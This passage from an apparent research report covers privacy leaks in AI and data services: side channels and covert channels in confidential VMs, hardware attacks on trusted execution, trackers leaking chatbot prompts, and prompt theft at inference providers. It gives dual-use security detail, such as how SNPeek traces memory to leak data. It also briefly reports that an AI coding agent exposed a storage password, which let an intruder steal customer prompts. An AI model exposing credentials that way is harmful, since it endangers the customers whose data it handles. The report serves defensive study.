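The researchers adapted the algorithm in two ways. First, they reduced the scale of the noise in each comparison from the usual 4/ε to 2/ε. They proved that this is enough because changing one upload cannot raise the number of groups at one moment and lower it at another. Second, they made the program enlarge the table whenever it is full, regardless of the noise, so that it never overflows. They lower the noisy limit to make this forced growth very unlikely. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit drops by about 60 groups, which wastes almost no space in a table of 700,000.

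Google has implemented the padding in its open-source library but not the randomised growth. The same paper lists four further channels without a repair:

| What an insider can watch | Access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages between CVMs | Network | Random padding, implemented |
| Memory in use | Host's monitoring tools | Randomised growth, proposed |
| When CVMs send messages | Network | None yet |
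| Which memory the program reads and writes | Full control of the host | None yet |
| Which parts of its code the program runs | Full control of the host | None yet |
| Which encrypted data in memory change | Full control of the host | None yet |

One option for the fourth channel is oblivious RAM, a technique that moves data around so that the memory locations a program accesses don't reveal which data it needs. It uses extra time and memory. The researchers suggest starting with a small oblivious memory and using AboveThreshold to decide when to move to a larger one.

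### What full control of the host reveals

*SNPeek*, a tool from researchers at Google and the German security centre CISPA, measures the channels in the last three rows on AMD processors. It runs in a modified hypervisor and marks the CVM's memory as unavailable. Whenever the program moves to a new 4-kilobyte page, the processor pauses it and notifies the hypervisor, so the attacker gets an ordered list of the pages the program used. By timing the processor's cache, the attacker can narrow each access down to 64 bytes.

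SNPeek also reads the encrypted memory directly. AMD's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so the attacker can see whether a 16-byte block has changed without being able to decrypt it.

The researchers applied the tool to a DP method that finds common items in people's data, such as new words that many Gboard users type. Google's code for this method left different traces depending on one person's data. To measure the leak, they used a simpler program with web addresses in place of words. The attacker submitted 99 copies of one address, and the target submitted either the same address or a different one. A simple classifier told the two cases apart every time, an advantage of 1, because the program ran its final loop twice when the target's address was different.

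Adding a random number of dummy addresses hid the length of the loop. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this took about 200 dummies on average. Attacks on the final loop did little better than the DP guarantee allowed. But another classifier, based on how often the program used each page during the earlier counting stage, beat the calculated limit because the proof covered only the number of times the loop ran.

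A second test used a list of 1,000 popular websites. The attacker tried to learn whether the target had visited any of the 301 whose addresses did not end in .com, .org or .net, since a country-specific ending can suggest where someone lives. With carefully chosen fake users, the attacker could always tell. The attacker could also often tell which of the 301 the target had visited, closing 44% of the gap between the best guess without side channels and certainty.

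Constant-time code was not a complete defence either. One program looked up a record by scanning the whole database, so an attacker who tracked only the pages it used learned almost nothing, with an advantage of 0.03. When the attacker also tracked changes in the encrypted memory, the advantage rose to 0.80. Tracking those changes also raised the advantage from 0.03 to 0.32 against an oblivious memory written by the messaging service Signal. Signal built it for a type of Intel hardware that does not have this weakness in the same form, so the result does not show a flaw in Signal's own service.

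These attacks have practical limits. The attacker must record traces of the same program beforehand, which is possible because the code is public. Tracing also made one program about 1,200 times slower, increasing its running time from 0.46 milliseconds to 0.56 seconds. If users' requests pass through an independent gateway, the attacker also needs the gateway's help to steer a particular person's data to a compromised machine.

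### Code that leaks on purpose

The fastest leak that *SNPeek* reports came from a program designed to cooperate with the attacker. Some confidential systems let outside parties supply functions. Google's Privacy Sandbox, for example, allowed advertising companies to run code on protected data inside a CVM. A software sandbox stopped that code from writing logs or sending messages.

The researchers wrote a function that leaked secret data through changes in encrypted memory. A 4-kilobyte page holds 256 encrypted blocks, one for each possible value of a byte. For each secret byte, the function changed the block whose position matched the byte's value, and the hypervisor detected which block had changed. This covert channel carried 497 kilobits per second without errors. At that speed, a 4,000-character prompt would leak in about 64 milliseconds.

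Attestation does not prevent this attack if the approved program can run unapproved code. Google's training system lets operators load private code at run time, provided it handles each user's data separately. The DP guarantee for the output then holds whatever the code does, but Daly and colleagues warn that side channels are an exception. In principle, a dishonest operator could use this code to send each user's data out through encrypted memory.

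Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude leaks through memory-access patterns and the processor's cache from the threats their CVMs protect against. AMD plans to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor in its newer processors. That would close the channel the covert function used, but *SNPeek* also describes a covert channel that signals through the choice of memory page.

### Attacks on the hardware

A stronger attacker can break the hardware's protection directly. TEE.fail, an attack researchers disclosed in October 2025, uses a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The attack extracted secret keys from both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding, sometimes including the keys that sign attestations. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the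 attacker must also control the machine's operating system kernel.

That requirement would stop many intruders, but an operator has physical access and control of the host. With a stolen attestation key, an operator could make an ordinary computer look like a CVM running approved code. In principle, the key service would then send that computer the decryption keys, and the operator could read the uploads directly.

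In 2025, KU Leuven announced a related attack called Battering RAM, which uses a custom module that costs less than 50 euros and also needs brief access to the server's motherboard. AMD's response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announced no plans for a fix because SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks.

Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD processors, needs no physical access, so an insider could carry it out without entering the data centre. Tom's Hardware reported that a malicious cloud host could interfere with how the processor routes memory traffic during startup, then read and change a CVM's memory and forge its attestation. The attack worked every time.

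Google has responded by relying less on the hardware. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new side channels in confidential hardware. In their system, phones encrypt their data so that the server can add up the encrypted values. Small groups of phones hold pieces of the decryption key and together can decrypt only the total, with DP noise already included. No server ever holds one person's data in readable form, even inside a CVM, so an attack on the hardware would not reveal that data. Google is introducing the method for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features on the phone. The method works for sums, but not for tasks such as having a language model read each transcript.

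### Serving models on confidential hardware

Private AI Compute, which Google announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on confidential hardware to answer phone users' requests. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, promised that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Google". Google applies DP to usage statistics, using the Confidential Federated Compute system (Google, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the cloud*), but not to the answers, which go only to the person who asked.

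A request first passes through a relay run by another company, Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the user's internet address from Google. It then goes to a server running in an AMD CVM, and finally to Google's own AI chips. These chips do not use CVMs, but Google describes them as a hardened platform with comparable protection, on which administrators cannot log in.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises about 100 days of consultants' work and lists 11 findings, none rated above medium risk. The review did not cover the AMD platform.

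One of the three medium-risk findings is a timing channel around the relay. Before sending a request, a phone proves to one Google server that it is genuine and receives an anonymous token. It then presents the token through the relay and sends its request to a different server. Neither server alone has both the device's identity and the request, but someone who can see the times at both servers can try to match the two. If only one person is using the service at that moment, the match is certain.

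Google calls this risk theoretical and says the service's many users add enough noise to make such matching difficult. NCC Group also rated the attack hard to carry out, but considered timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system because a single insider might succeed with little chance of detection.

Google's argument works better for ordinary requests than for unusual ones. Suppose 2,000 people send requests in the seconds after Alice's phone gets its token. If she sends a short question, it is one of about 2,000 candidates. But if she uploads a long document, and only one request in a thousand is that large, about two candidates remain. Other users' requests also hide hers less when the service is quiet, and unlike DP noise, they provide no guaranteed minimum of noise.

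Anderson and colleagues also found that the system does not pad messages, so an observer can tell the length of each request and answer. The timing of a request can also reveal information, for instance when a phone sends a summary request just after a call. They recommend padding for sensitive uses.

Their most important reservation is that Google as an organisation could authorise a server that copies users' data, although the design should stop a single dishonest employee from doing so. Phones in Confidential Federated Compute check the server's attestation against public records. With Private AI Compute, a central Google system checks the attestation instead and authorises the server to use the decryption key. Outside auditors could check the running software only if Google gave them internal access. Google publishes fingerprints of the programs it runs and plans to let outside experts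 inspect the attestations.

Anderson and colleagues consider some trust in Google unavoidable. Computing directly on encrypted data would remove the need for that trust, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks such methods can handle.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing also run AI models in protected environments on the companies' servers, for tasks too demanding for a phone. Daly and colleagues caution that the three systems differ in their guarantees and in how much outsiders can inspect. Cheu and colleagues add that such services differ in how far users must trust the operator. *SNPeek* treats Apple's use of third-party gateways as a real obstacle to side-channel attacks on a chosen person. It also discusses a separate Meta system for usage statistics, which runs the same kind of DP count as Google's on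 Intel hardware. Meta's paper on that system does not discuss defences against hardware side channels, and Meta has not published the code.

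## What escapes through logs, trackers and resellers?

Confidential hardware protects a prompt only while an approved program is processing it. On an ordinary AI service, several companies handle the prompt in readable form, and any of them may keep a copy. Someone who obtains a copy can read the prompt directly instead of inferring it from delays or message sizes. A DP proof about the model does not cover prompts.

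Suppose Alice asks a chatbot on a health website about medication for anxiety. Advertising and analytics scripts on the page may be able to read her question in her browser. The website then sends it to a relay, which passes it to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own servers. That provider may forward it to another company. Encryption protects the question as it travels between these companies, but each of them decrypts it. If the website, the relay and the provider each keep a log and a backup of that log, normal operation leaves six copies of Alice's question.

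Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor also leave prompt logs on the user's own computer, according to Cisco Talos, a security research group. Talos has collected enough of these logs to study how criminals use AI.

### Trackers on the chat page

Many websites include scripts from advertising and analytics companies that report what visitors do, and these scripts routinely read the page's title. Most chatbots give each conversation a title that summarises the user's first question. If Alice's conversation is called "Anxiety medication side effects", the script sends that title to the tracking company.

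Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for such leaks on 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, of which 25 were general-purpose and 17 specialised in health, law or education. The researchers typed the same prompts into each general-purpose chatbot, moved between conversations and recorded everything the browser sent. One prompt asked for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. On the health chatbots, one prompt mentioned symptoms of anxiety and an interest in medication.

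In one study, 21 of 42 websites sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, and nine sent the exact text of prompts. Among the general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked conversation content, and 11 of those also sent trackers the user's email address. A tracker that receives both can link a question to the person who asked it.

This evidence is more direct than an inference from a traffic classifier, because the researchers found their own words in the outgoing data. It does not show what the tracking companies did with those words. The researchers accepted every cookie request and kept all default settings, so the figures apply to people who do the same.

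Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine prominent services in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study led by the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties. Some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies, so refusing those cookies reduced the exposure.

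Some providers let anyone who had a conversation's web address open it without logging in, so a tracker that received the address could access the full conversation. Oliveira and colleagues notified the affected providers and the European data protection authorities. In the United States, users have filed class-action complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity, alleging that trackers on the companies' sites passed on the content of conversations.

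Giving every conversation the same title would stop the most common leak that Bekos and colleagues found. But a script could still read the text of the page, so it is safer to keep all third-party scripts off chat pages.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Users and researchers can watch what leaves a browser but not what happens on the servers behind it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports an indirect test by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos. From July to November 2026, the company sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing fake secrets.

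The secrets were web links, server names, passwords and login keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. They existed nowhere else (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The AWS keys opened empty accounts, so a thief gained nothing by using them, but Dragos could see every attempt.

The method needs only a record of which secret went into which prompt, along with the time, the service and the privacy settings. Nobody could guess a long random key, so when a person or program uses one, the record shows which prompt they read. A single use is enough to show this, whereas an attacker who relies on timing may need many measurements.

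One request may pass through several companies, which makes it harder to work out which one leaked the prompt. Researchers can narrow this down by comparing routes. If secrets leak from every route that ends at one company's models, but not from similar routes to other models, that company probably leaked them.

### Break-ins, resellers and ignored settings

Dragos found that intruders had been stealing data from three inference providers, in one case since mid-July. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the largest theft involved a couple of hundred AWS keys, each of which Dragos had sent in one request to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The thief took every request Dragos sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected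 before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic as it arrived.

Within hours, the thieves were testing some of the keys, searching for more credentials and trying to create new accounts to keep access. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos concludes that the thieves almost certainly copied those requests too.

The second finding concerns a marketplace for AI services where sellers compete to run a customer's request at the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers were reading these requests without a break-in, by switching on ordinary request logging. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand.

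A customer could end up on this marketplace without choosing it. One of the keys the same person tested had gone to a different relay, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. That relay has told Dragos it stopped. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify.

The third finding concerns zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts or answers after serving them. Some of the requests that intruders stole were marked ZDR. A Chinese AI company's systems also opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The same systems opened links in prompts sent to American companies that host the same models, which suggests that these companies were passing prompts back to the developer.

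Dragos did not name the company. On 24 November MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, explained similar behaviour on its own systems. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the links and found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, still advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

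Automatic monitoring can explain why a program opened a link, but it doesn't explain every incident. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link from that prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it from six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

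### What fake secrets can miss

The method can prove that a leak happened but not that a service is safe, because someone who reads prompts out of curiosity, or collects them to train a model, may never try the passwords in them. Suppose researchers send 10,000 prompts containing secrets through a provider and nobody uses any of the secrets. The researchers can be 95% confident that thieves use secrets from fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000. But if thieves try only one in a hundred of the secrets they read, they could be copying 3% of all prompts.

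Even that estimate assumes theft is spread evenly over time. In the largest case Dragos found, the evidence came from a few short periods, and a tester who sent nothing during those periods would have missed it.

An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because some AI services open links to answer a question and security software may check them for malware. An immediate visit could be harmless, but a visit weeks later shows that somebody kept the link. The Hacker News reports that one large American provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

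Dragos withheld the providers' names, which makes its findings hard for outsiders to check, but a disclosure by the inference provider Together AI supports part of its account. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing, and an AI coding agent then accidentally published a password to the storage. An intruder downloaded the samples, searched them for credentials and tested those they found, five of which were Dragos's fakes.

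### How OpenRouter responded

Dragos had tested several services through OpenRouter, the relay whose merged accounts let customers share a prompt cache. OpenRouter said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published three days after the research, that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It had not named the three by 1 December. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (providers' access points for particular models), some because Dragos had flagged the provider and others as a precaution.

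The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems. The company is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually and is checking network routes for hidden forwarding. It will require evidence from providers before restoring an endpoint's ZDR status.

Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, argues that there was no security breach, only providers breaking their promises. This fairly describes the ignored settings but overlooks the three providers that intruders had broken into. Rašić is still right that a customer who sets the ZDR option asks OpenRouter to choose providers that have promised not to keep data, and that the setting cannot make them keep that promise.

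A relay can also be a weak point, because it holds login keys for every provider it uses. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a server running LiteLLM, an open-source program for relaying requests. The attackers collected the keys for model providers, the program's master key and the login details for its database.

### Why operators keep prompts

Operators have ordinary reasons to store prompts. An engineer investigating a wrong answer needs to see the prompt that produced it. Staff looking for fraud or attempts to build weapons may need to compare requests made over several days, which they can do only if the service stores them. MiniMax's link collection was part of its security monitoring, and Together AI kept its samples for testing.

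Operators may also have a legal duty to keep data. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in the *New York Times*'s copyright case. China's rules for public generative AI services, by contrast, forbid providers from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user, or unlawfully passing users' records to others.

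Zero data retention (ZDR) is a compromise between these needs and the user's privacy, and it has gaps even when the provider keeps its promise. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* defines it as not routinely storing prompts and responses after processing. The word "routinely" allows exceptions, such as material that a court orders the provider to preserve. Features such as saved files and conversation history require storage. Providers may also differ on whether a prefix cache counts as retention.

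A zero data retention (ZDR) promise binds only the companies that make it. ZDR at Alice's inference provider does not stop the health website from saving her question, or a script on the page from sending it to an advertiser. People may also choose the wrong setting. On OpenRouter, turning off training excludes providers that train on customers' data but not those that only store it.

Users often don't know which companies handle their data. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a security incident at Fireworks AI, an inference provider, exposed some conversations from the note-taking app Notion, whose users might never have heard of the provider.

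### Where each protection acts

| Measure | Where it acts | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Removing private details before sending | User's device | Leaks of any details left in |
| Keeping third-party scripts off chat pages | Browser | Copying on servers |
| Choosing specific providers | Relay | Break-ins at those providers |
| Removing private details before logging | Each company's logs | Copying of prompts as they arrive |
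| Keeping logs for less time | Logs and backups | Copying of prompts as they arrive |
| Attested processing on confidential hardware | Provider's servers | Attacks on the approved software |

Shorter retention prevents a smaller share of the theft the longer an intruder stays. If a provider keeps prompts for 30 days, an intruder with one day of access gets 31 days of prompts, compared with one day's worth under ZDR. An intruder who stays for 120 days gets 150 days of prompts, compared with 120 under ZDR, so ZDR reduces the theft by only a fifth. Moore said of the three break-ins that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

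The retention limit also has to cover backups. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days but keeps each backup for 90, a prompt can remain stored for 120 days.

Removing private details before logging is imperfect because software can fail to recognise them. The marking tool in the *DP-Fusion* experiments had a 3.9% miss rate. At that rate, if the tool missed each word independently, a prompt with 20 sensitive words would have a 55% chance of entering the log with at least one still readable. Passwords and keys are easier to find than personal details because many follow fixed patterns.

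Removing sensitive details on the user's device keeps them from every company on the route, including one that copies live traffic. This works for login keys and private links, which the model rarely needs, but Alice can't get useful advice about her medication without naming it. Dragos recommends choosing the providers behind a relay, checking that privacy settings really change the route, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. Sending sensitive material directly to an established provider removes some companies from the route, though that provider can still be breached. Developers can also put fake secrets in their own prompts and treat any use of one as a sign of a leak.

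Attested processing would, in principle, expose a reseller that switched on logging. But the approved program still has to read the prompt and may have flaws. NEAR AI (2026), whose cloud service has a confidential mode, reported that an intruder broke into one of its servers in November through a flaw in the serving program SGLang. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

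Running a model on one's own computer removes the other companies. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks most teams should run models locally only for their most sensitive work. The files Cisco Talos collected show that logs on one's own computer are still a risk.

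## What would a privacy claim about a whole system have to state, and can it be tested?

Dragos's fake secrets could prove that a provider had leaked prompts, but not that a provider was safe. Claims about side channels are just as hard to confirm, and most are too vague to test. For example, a company that advertises "differential privacy with ε = 1" has not said whose data it protects, who might be watching or what that person can see.

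Suppose the hospital now runs its count in a commercial cloud, on several confidential virtual machines. A complete privacy claim about this service would need an entry in every row of the table below.

| Part of the claim | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Whose data | Patients in the hospital's records, but not the analysts who send queries |
| Privacy unit | Everything about one patient, added or removed |
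| Observer | A cloud employee who can watch the network and the host's monitoring tools, but cannot modify the hypervisor |
| Signals | The published count, the length of messages between machines, the memory in use and the reply time |
| Budget | An ε and δ for each signal, and the number of releases they cover |
| Assumptions | The hardware keeps memory secret, the limit on running time holds for this processor, and the machines send internal messages on a fixed schedule |

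Changing one row can invalidate others. For example, if the employee could modify the hypervisor, the list of signals would be incomplete, because a modified hypervisor can track which parts of memory the program reads. The privacy unit is also easy to get wrong. Google's descriptions of its Recorder analysis differ on whether the unit is an upload or a user.

### The NIST guidelines

The closest thing to an official checklist is Special Publication 800-226, which Near and colleagues wrote for the US standards agency NIST. NIST released a draft in December 2023 and the final version in March 2025, after changes that it says made the language more precise.

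In the draft, Near and colleagues arrange the parts of a DP guarantee in a pyramid. The top has ε and the privacy unit, the middle has correct algorithms, side channels and security, and the bottom has access control, the threat model and data collection. Each part depends on the ones below it, so a small ε gives little protection if an intruder can copy the raw data.

The draft includes a useful check for a privacy unit, in which the developer describes a possible harm as two hypotheses and asks whether the datasets that match them are neighbours. In its example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month, and a rival wants to know whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the privacy unit is one purchase, datasets matching these two hypotheses are not neighbours, and the guarantee does not stop the rival from telling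 them apart.

A privacy claim can also mislead if it leaves out δ. Many systems measure privacy loss in zCDP and then convert it to ε and δ. Near and colleagues show that a single zCDP guarantee can be converted to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A company that reported only ε could choose the smaller value to make its privacy protection look stronger.

They also warn about publishing exact statistics alongside private ones, because the privacy guarantee covers only the private ones. An unprotected side channel has the same effect as an unplanned release of exact statistics.

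The draft's advice on side channels is less complete. Its example of a timing leak is a query that runs slowly only if Joe is in the data. Near and colleagues recommend careful programming when analysts can write their own queries and time them, and consider the problem less serious when they cannot. But the insider who watched Google's message lengths only needed to add invented users to an ordinary count, not write a query. The draft also gives no method for including a remaining timing leak in the total ε.

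### Adding up the signals

Suppose the hospital publishes its count with ε = 1 and protects three other signals with ε = 0.5 each. It pads the messages between machines by random amounts, enlarges its memory at random moments and delays its reply by a random time.

For someone who sees all four signals, the total privacy loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of any particular view with and without Alice's record. This ratio is the product of four ratios, one for each signal given the signals before it. These are at most e^1, e^0.5, e^0.5 and e^0.5, so their product is at most e^2.5. If each of the three added protections has δ = 10⁻⁶, the total δ is about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

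The limit on how far the odds can shift therefore rises from a factor of about 2.7 to about 12.2. Someone who starts with even odds that Alice is in the data could be right up to 92% of the time, compared with 73% from the count alone. The draft guidelines by Near and colleagues describe ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong privacy in most cases. The hospital's count meets that standard, but its service as a whole does not.

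The total is smaller for people who see less.

| Observer | What they see | Total ε | Limit on the shift in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of the published count | Count | 1 | 2.7 |
| Analyst who times the reply | Count and reply time | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Employee who also watches the network | Count, reply time and message length | 2 | 7.4 |
| Employee who also monitors memory use | All four protected signals | 2.5 | 12.2 |
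| Employee with full control of the host | All four, plus the memory access pattern | No useful bound | No useful bound |

The analyst's total is correct only if the random delay hides every effect of a patient's record on the running time. Enlarging the memory takes time, so the reply time depends on when the memory was enlarged. If the proof for the delay treats that moment as already known, the memory's ε also counts towards the analyst's total, raising it to 2, even though the analyst never sees the memory.

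In the last row, the program might read an extra page of memory whenever Alice is in the data. The combined guarantee then has δ = 1, as with Alice's slow query, and protecting the other four signals does not improve it.

The hospital cannot fill the gap with a measured value, because a better attack could reveal more than the one tested.

To bring the total for the four protected signals back to 1, the hospital could set ε = 0.4 for the count and 0.2 for each of the others. The published count would then be off by more than 3 about 30% of the time, instead of 5%. If one record can change the running time by at most a millisecond, the average delay would rise from 28 to about 70 milliseconds. The hospital could also pad every message to a fixed public maximum, which would use more bandwidth but none of the privacy budget.

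### Numbers that do not add

The four values of ε add up because they all describe the same change to the data, adding or removing one patient. Some proofs instead consider replacing one record with another. This amounts to removing one record and adding one, so a guarantee for replacement is typically twice as strong, as Annamalai, Balle and colleagues explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025).

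Suppose the hospital had proved ε = 1 for the count under replacement, but ε = 0.5 for each of the other signals under addition and removal. Each 0.5 becomes 1 under replacement, so the total is 4 instead of 2.5. A guarantee under replacement can't be converted the other way. A program that publishes the exact number of patients is perfectly private under replacement, because replacing a patient never changes that number, but it has no useful guarantee under addition and removal.

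A training ε and a prompt cache's advantage have even less in common. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 limits how well anyone who has the model can distinguish two training sets that differ in one sequence of text. The advantage of 0.98 that Sun and Xiao measured is how well other customers can distinguish two versions of one account's prompts, and it corresponds to a δ instead of an ε. Adding the two numbers therefore wouldn't describe the risk to anyone.

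A provider could try to cover training data and prompts in a single claim by comparing a world with all of Alice's data to a world with none of it. If she wrote 50 of the training sequences, the rule for groups of records gives ε = 100 and a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. The leak from the cache would add to that. Separate claims about training data and prompts, each with its own observer, are more informative.

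### What an audit can show

Researchers test DP claims with audits. The auditor chooses a dataset and a distinctive extra record, called a canary, and runs the mechanism many times with and without it. An attacker then looks at each output and guesses whether the canary was in the data. DP limits how accurate those guesses can be, so the results give a lower limit on the true ε:

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate).

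Suppose the attacker detects the canary 40% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a negligible δ. The true ε is then at least ln 8, about 2.1, so a claim of ε = 1 is false.

The number of runs limits the ε an audit can demonstrate. If an attacker makes no mistakes in n runs without the canary, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. So even with a perfect attacker, the audit can demonstrate an ε of at most about ln(n/3), which is 5.8 for 1,000 runs. Demonstrating an ε of 10 would take about 66,000 runs with the canary and as many without. Nobody can train a large model that many times, so newer audits plant many canaries in a few runs, or in one.

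Annamalai and colleagues want audits to be efficient, tight and end-to-end. An audit is tight if its estimate comes close to the proven ε. They call it end-to-end if it tests the software without modifying it, which is a narrower use of the term than in "end-to-end privacy". In 2025 they found that researchers could audit simple mechanisms efficiently and tightly, but were far from doing so for DP-SGD.

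They also argue that an audit that finds no violation can assure users, at some level of confidence, that the software is private. This claim is too strong. Kifer and colleagues point out that DP has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible output, while an audit tries a few pairs and a particular attack. The audit's confidence level accounts for chance in the results of that attack, but not for the possibility that somebody will invent a better one.

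An audit that examined only the hospital's published counts would also miss that the reply is slower when Alice is in the data. The auditor can fix this by giving the attacker the reply times too. Sun and Xiao's two-world tests use timing in this way, and their definition of the attacker's view also includes error codes and billing records. *SNPeek* does something similar with memory traces. These tests can refute a claim about a whole system if the auditor thinks to record the right signals.

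### Finding the faulty step

An audit that detects a leak usually can't identify its cause. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) describe a test of the program's internals that takes less computation. They run the software once and record every noisy value it produces. Then they run it on a neighbouring dataset, replacing the new noisy values with the recorded ones.

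Anything the program computes only from the noisy values should now be identical in both runs. A difference means some later step used the raw data, as when the statistician redraws the noise after checking the true count. The tool also measures how much the extra record changes the input to each noise step and compares this with the sensitivity the developer declared.

Researchers tested 12 open-source libraries, including the DP training library Opacus, and found 13 privacy violations. Some came from incorrect sensitivities in preprocessing and others from steps that depended on the data when they should not have. This is strong evidence that developers often get DP wrong, since many of these libraries exist to help others avoid such mistakes.

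The test compares values, not running times. The slow scan of Alice's file would probably pass because it happens before the noise step and changes the count by only 1, as declared.

Operators can also use cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs to show that they ran a stated algorithm without revealing the data. Cebere and colleagues note that such a proof doesn't establish that the algorithm is private. An operator could run a flawed algorithm exactly as stated and still produce a valid proof.

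### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof can cover every dataset, but people make mistakes in writing proofs and turning them into software. Some researchers therefore write their proofs in a language that lets a computer check them.

SampCert, which de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues describe in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2025), contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in the language Lean. The proofs show that its programs for generating whole-number Laplace and Gaussian noise draw from exactly the right distributions, which rules out the gaps that Mironov exploited. Amazon Web Services uses these programs in its DP products.

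SampCert represents a mechanism as a function that turns a list of records into a probability distribution over results, and this definition does not include running time. It therefore treats two programs that produce the same distribution as interchangeable, even if one takes longer to generate large values. It includes two Laplace generators and can switch between them for speed.

The verified generators also follow the methods of Canonne and colleagues. Jin and colleagues found that the running time of these methods grows with the size of the noise. SampCert's proof does not show whether the deployed code has the same timing leak.

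In *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic* (2026), Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues extend this kind of checking to the structure of a DP library. Their system, Clutch-DP, uses the proof checker Rocq. They verified software that refuses a query if the remaining budget cannot cover it, and AboveThreshold, the algorithm that Google's researchers adapted to hide memory growth. The developer can choose any definition of neighbouring datasets but has to state it. The verified programs imitate features of the OpenDP library in a small research language, so the proofs do not cover OpenDP's own code.

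Clutch-DP can also verify a cache that stores noisy answers and reuses them when an analyst repeats a query. The repeated answer uses no privacy budget, because it reveals nothing new about the patients. But it may arrive sooner, and an analyst who notices could learn that a colleague had already asked the same question. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the patients' data, not the analysts' queries.

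The guarantees of Clutch-DP and SampCert cover only the program's results. Other proofs also cover running time. Ratliff and Vadhan apply DP to the output and running time together, and *MammothDP* proves timing privacy for a complete training algorithm. Both use an idealised machine. *MammothDP* assumes, for example, that the program can safely read memory it has not yet filled. A computer could check such proofs if researchers gave it a formal model of how long each instruction takes, but the result would apply only to processors that behave like the model.

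### Can differential privacy be the wrong yardstick?

A system can have a correct privacy proof that covers every signal and still protect the wrong thing. *Sprinkle Differential Privacy on a Bit of Everything* (2026), a talk at the Real World Crypto conference, makes this objection using the example of searchable encryption, which lets a customer store encrypted records on someone else's server and search them there. The server cannot read the records, but it can see which ones each search retrieves. Some schemes randomise this access pattern so that it satisfies DP, which has less overhead than hiding it completely.

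The talk describes attacks on two such schemes. The attacks approximately reconstructed the stored data, even though both schemes satisfied their definition of DP.

Pöllman and Tang (2025), in *Differentially Private Access in Encrypted Search*, reach the same conclusion about two schemes for range queries, such as a search for all patients aged 40 to 50. In their tests on real-world datasets, DP access patterns gave weak protection and in some cases greatly reduced speed or correctness. The talk and the paper probably concern the same two schemes, so they count as one piece of evidence.

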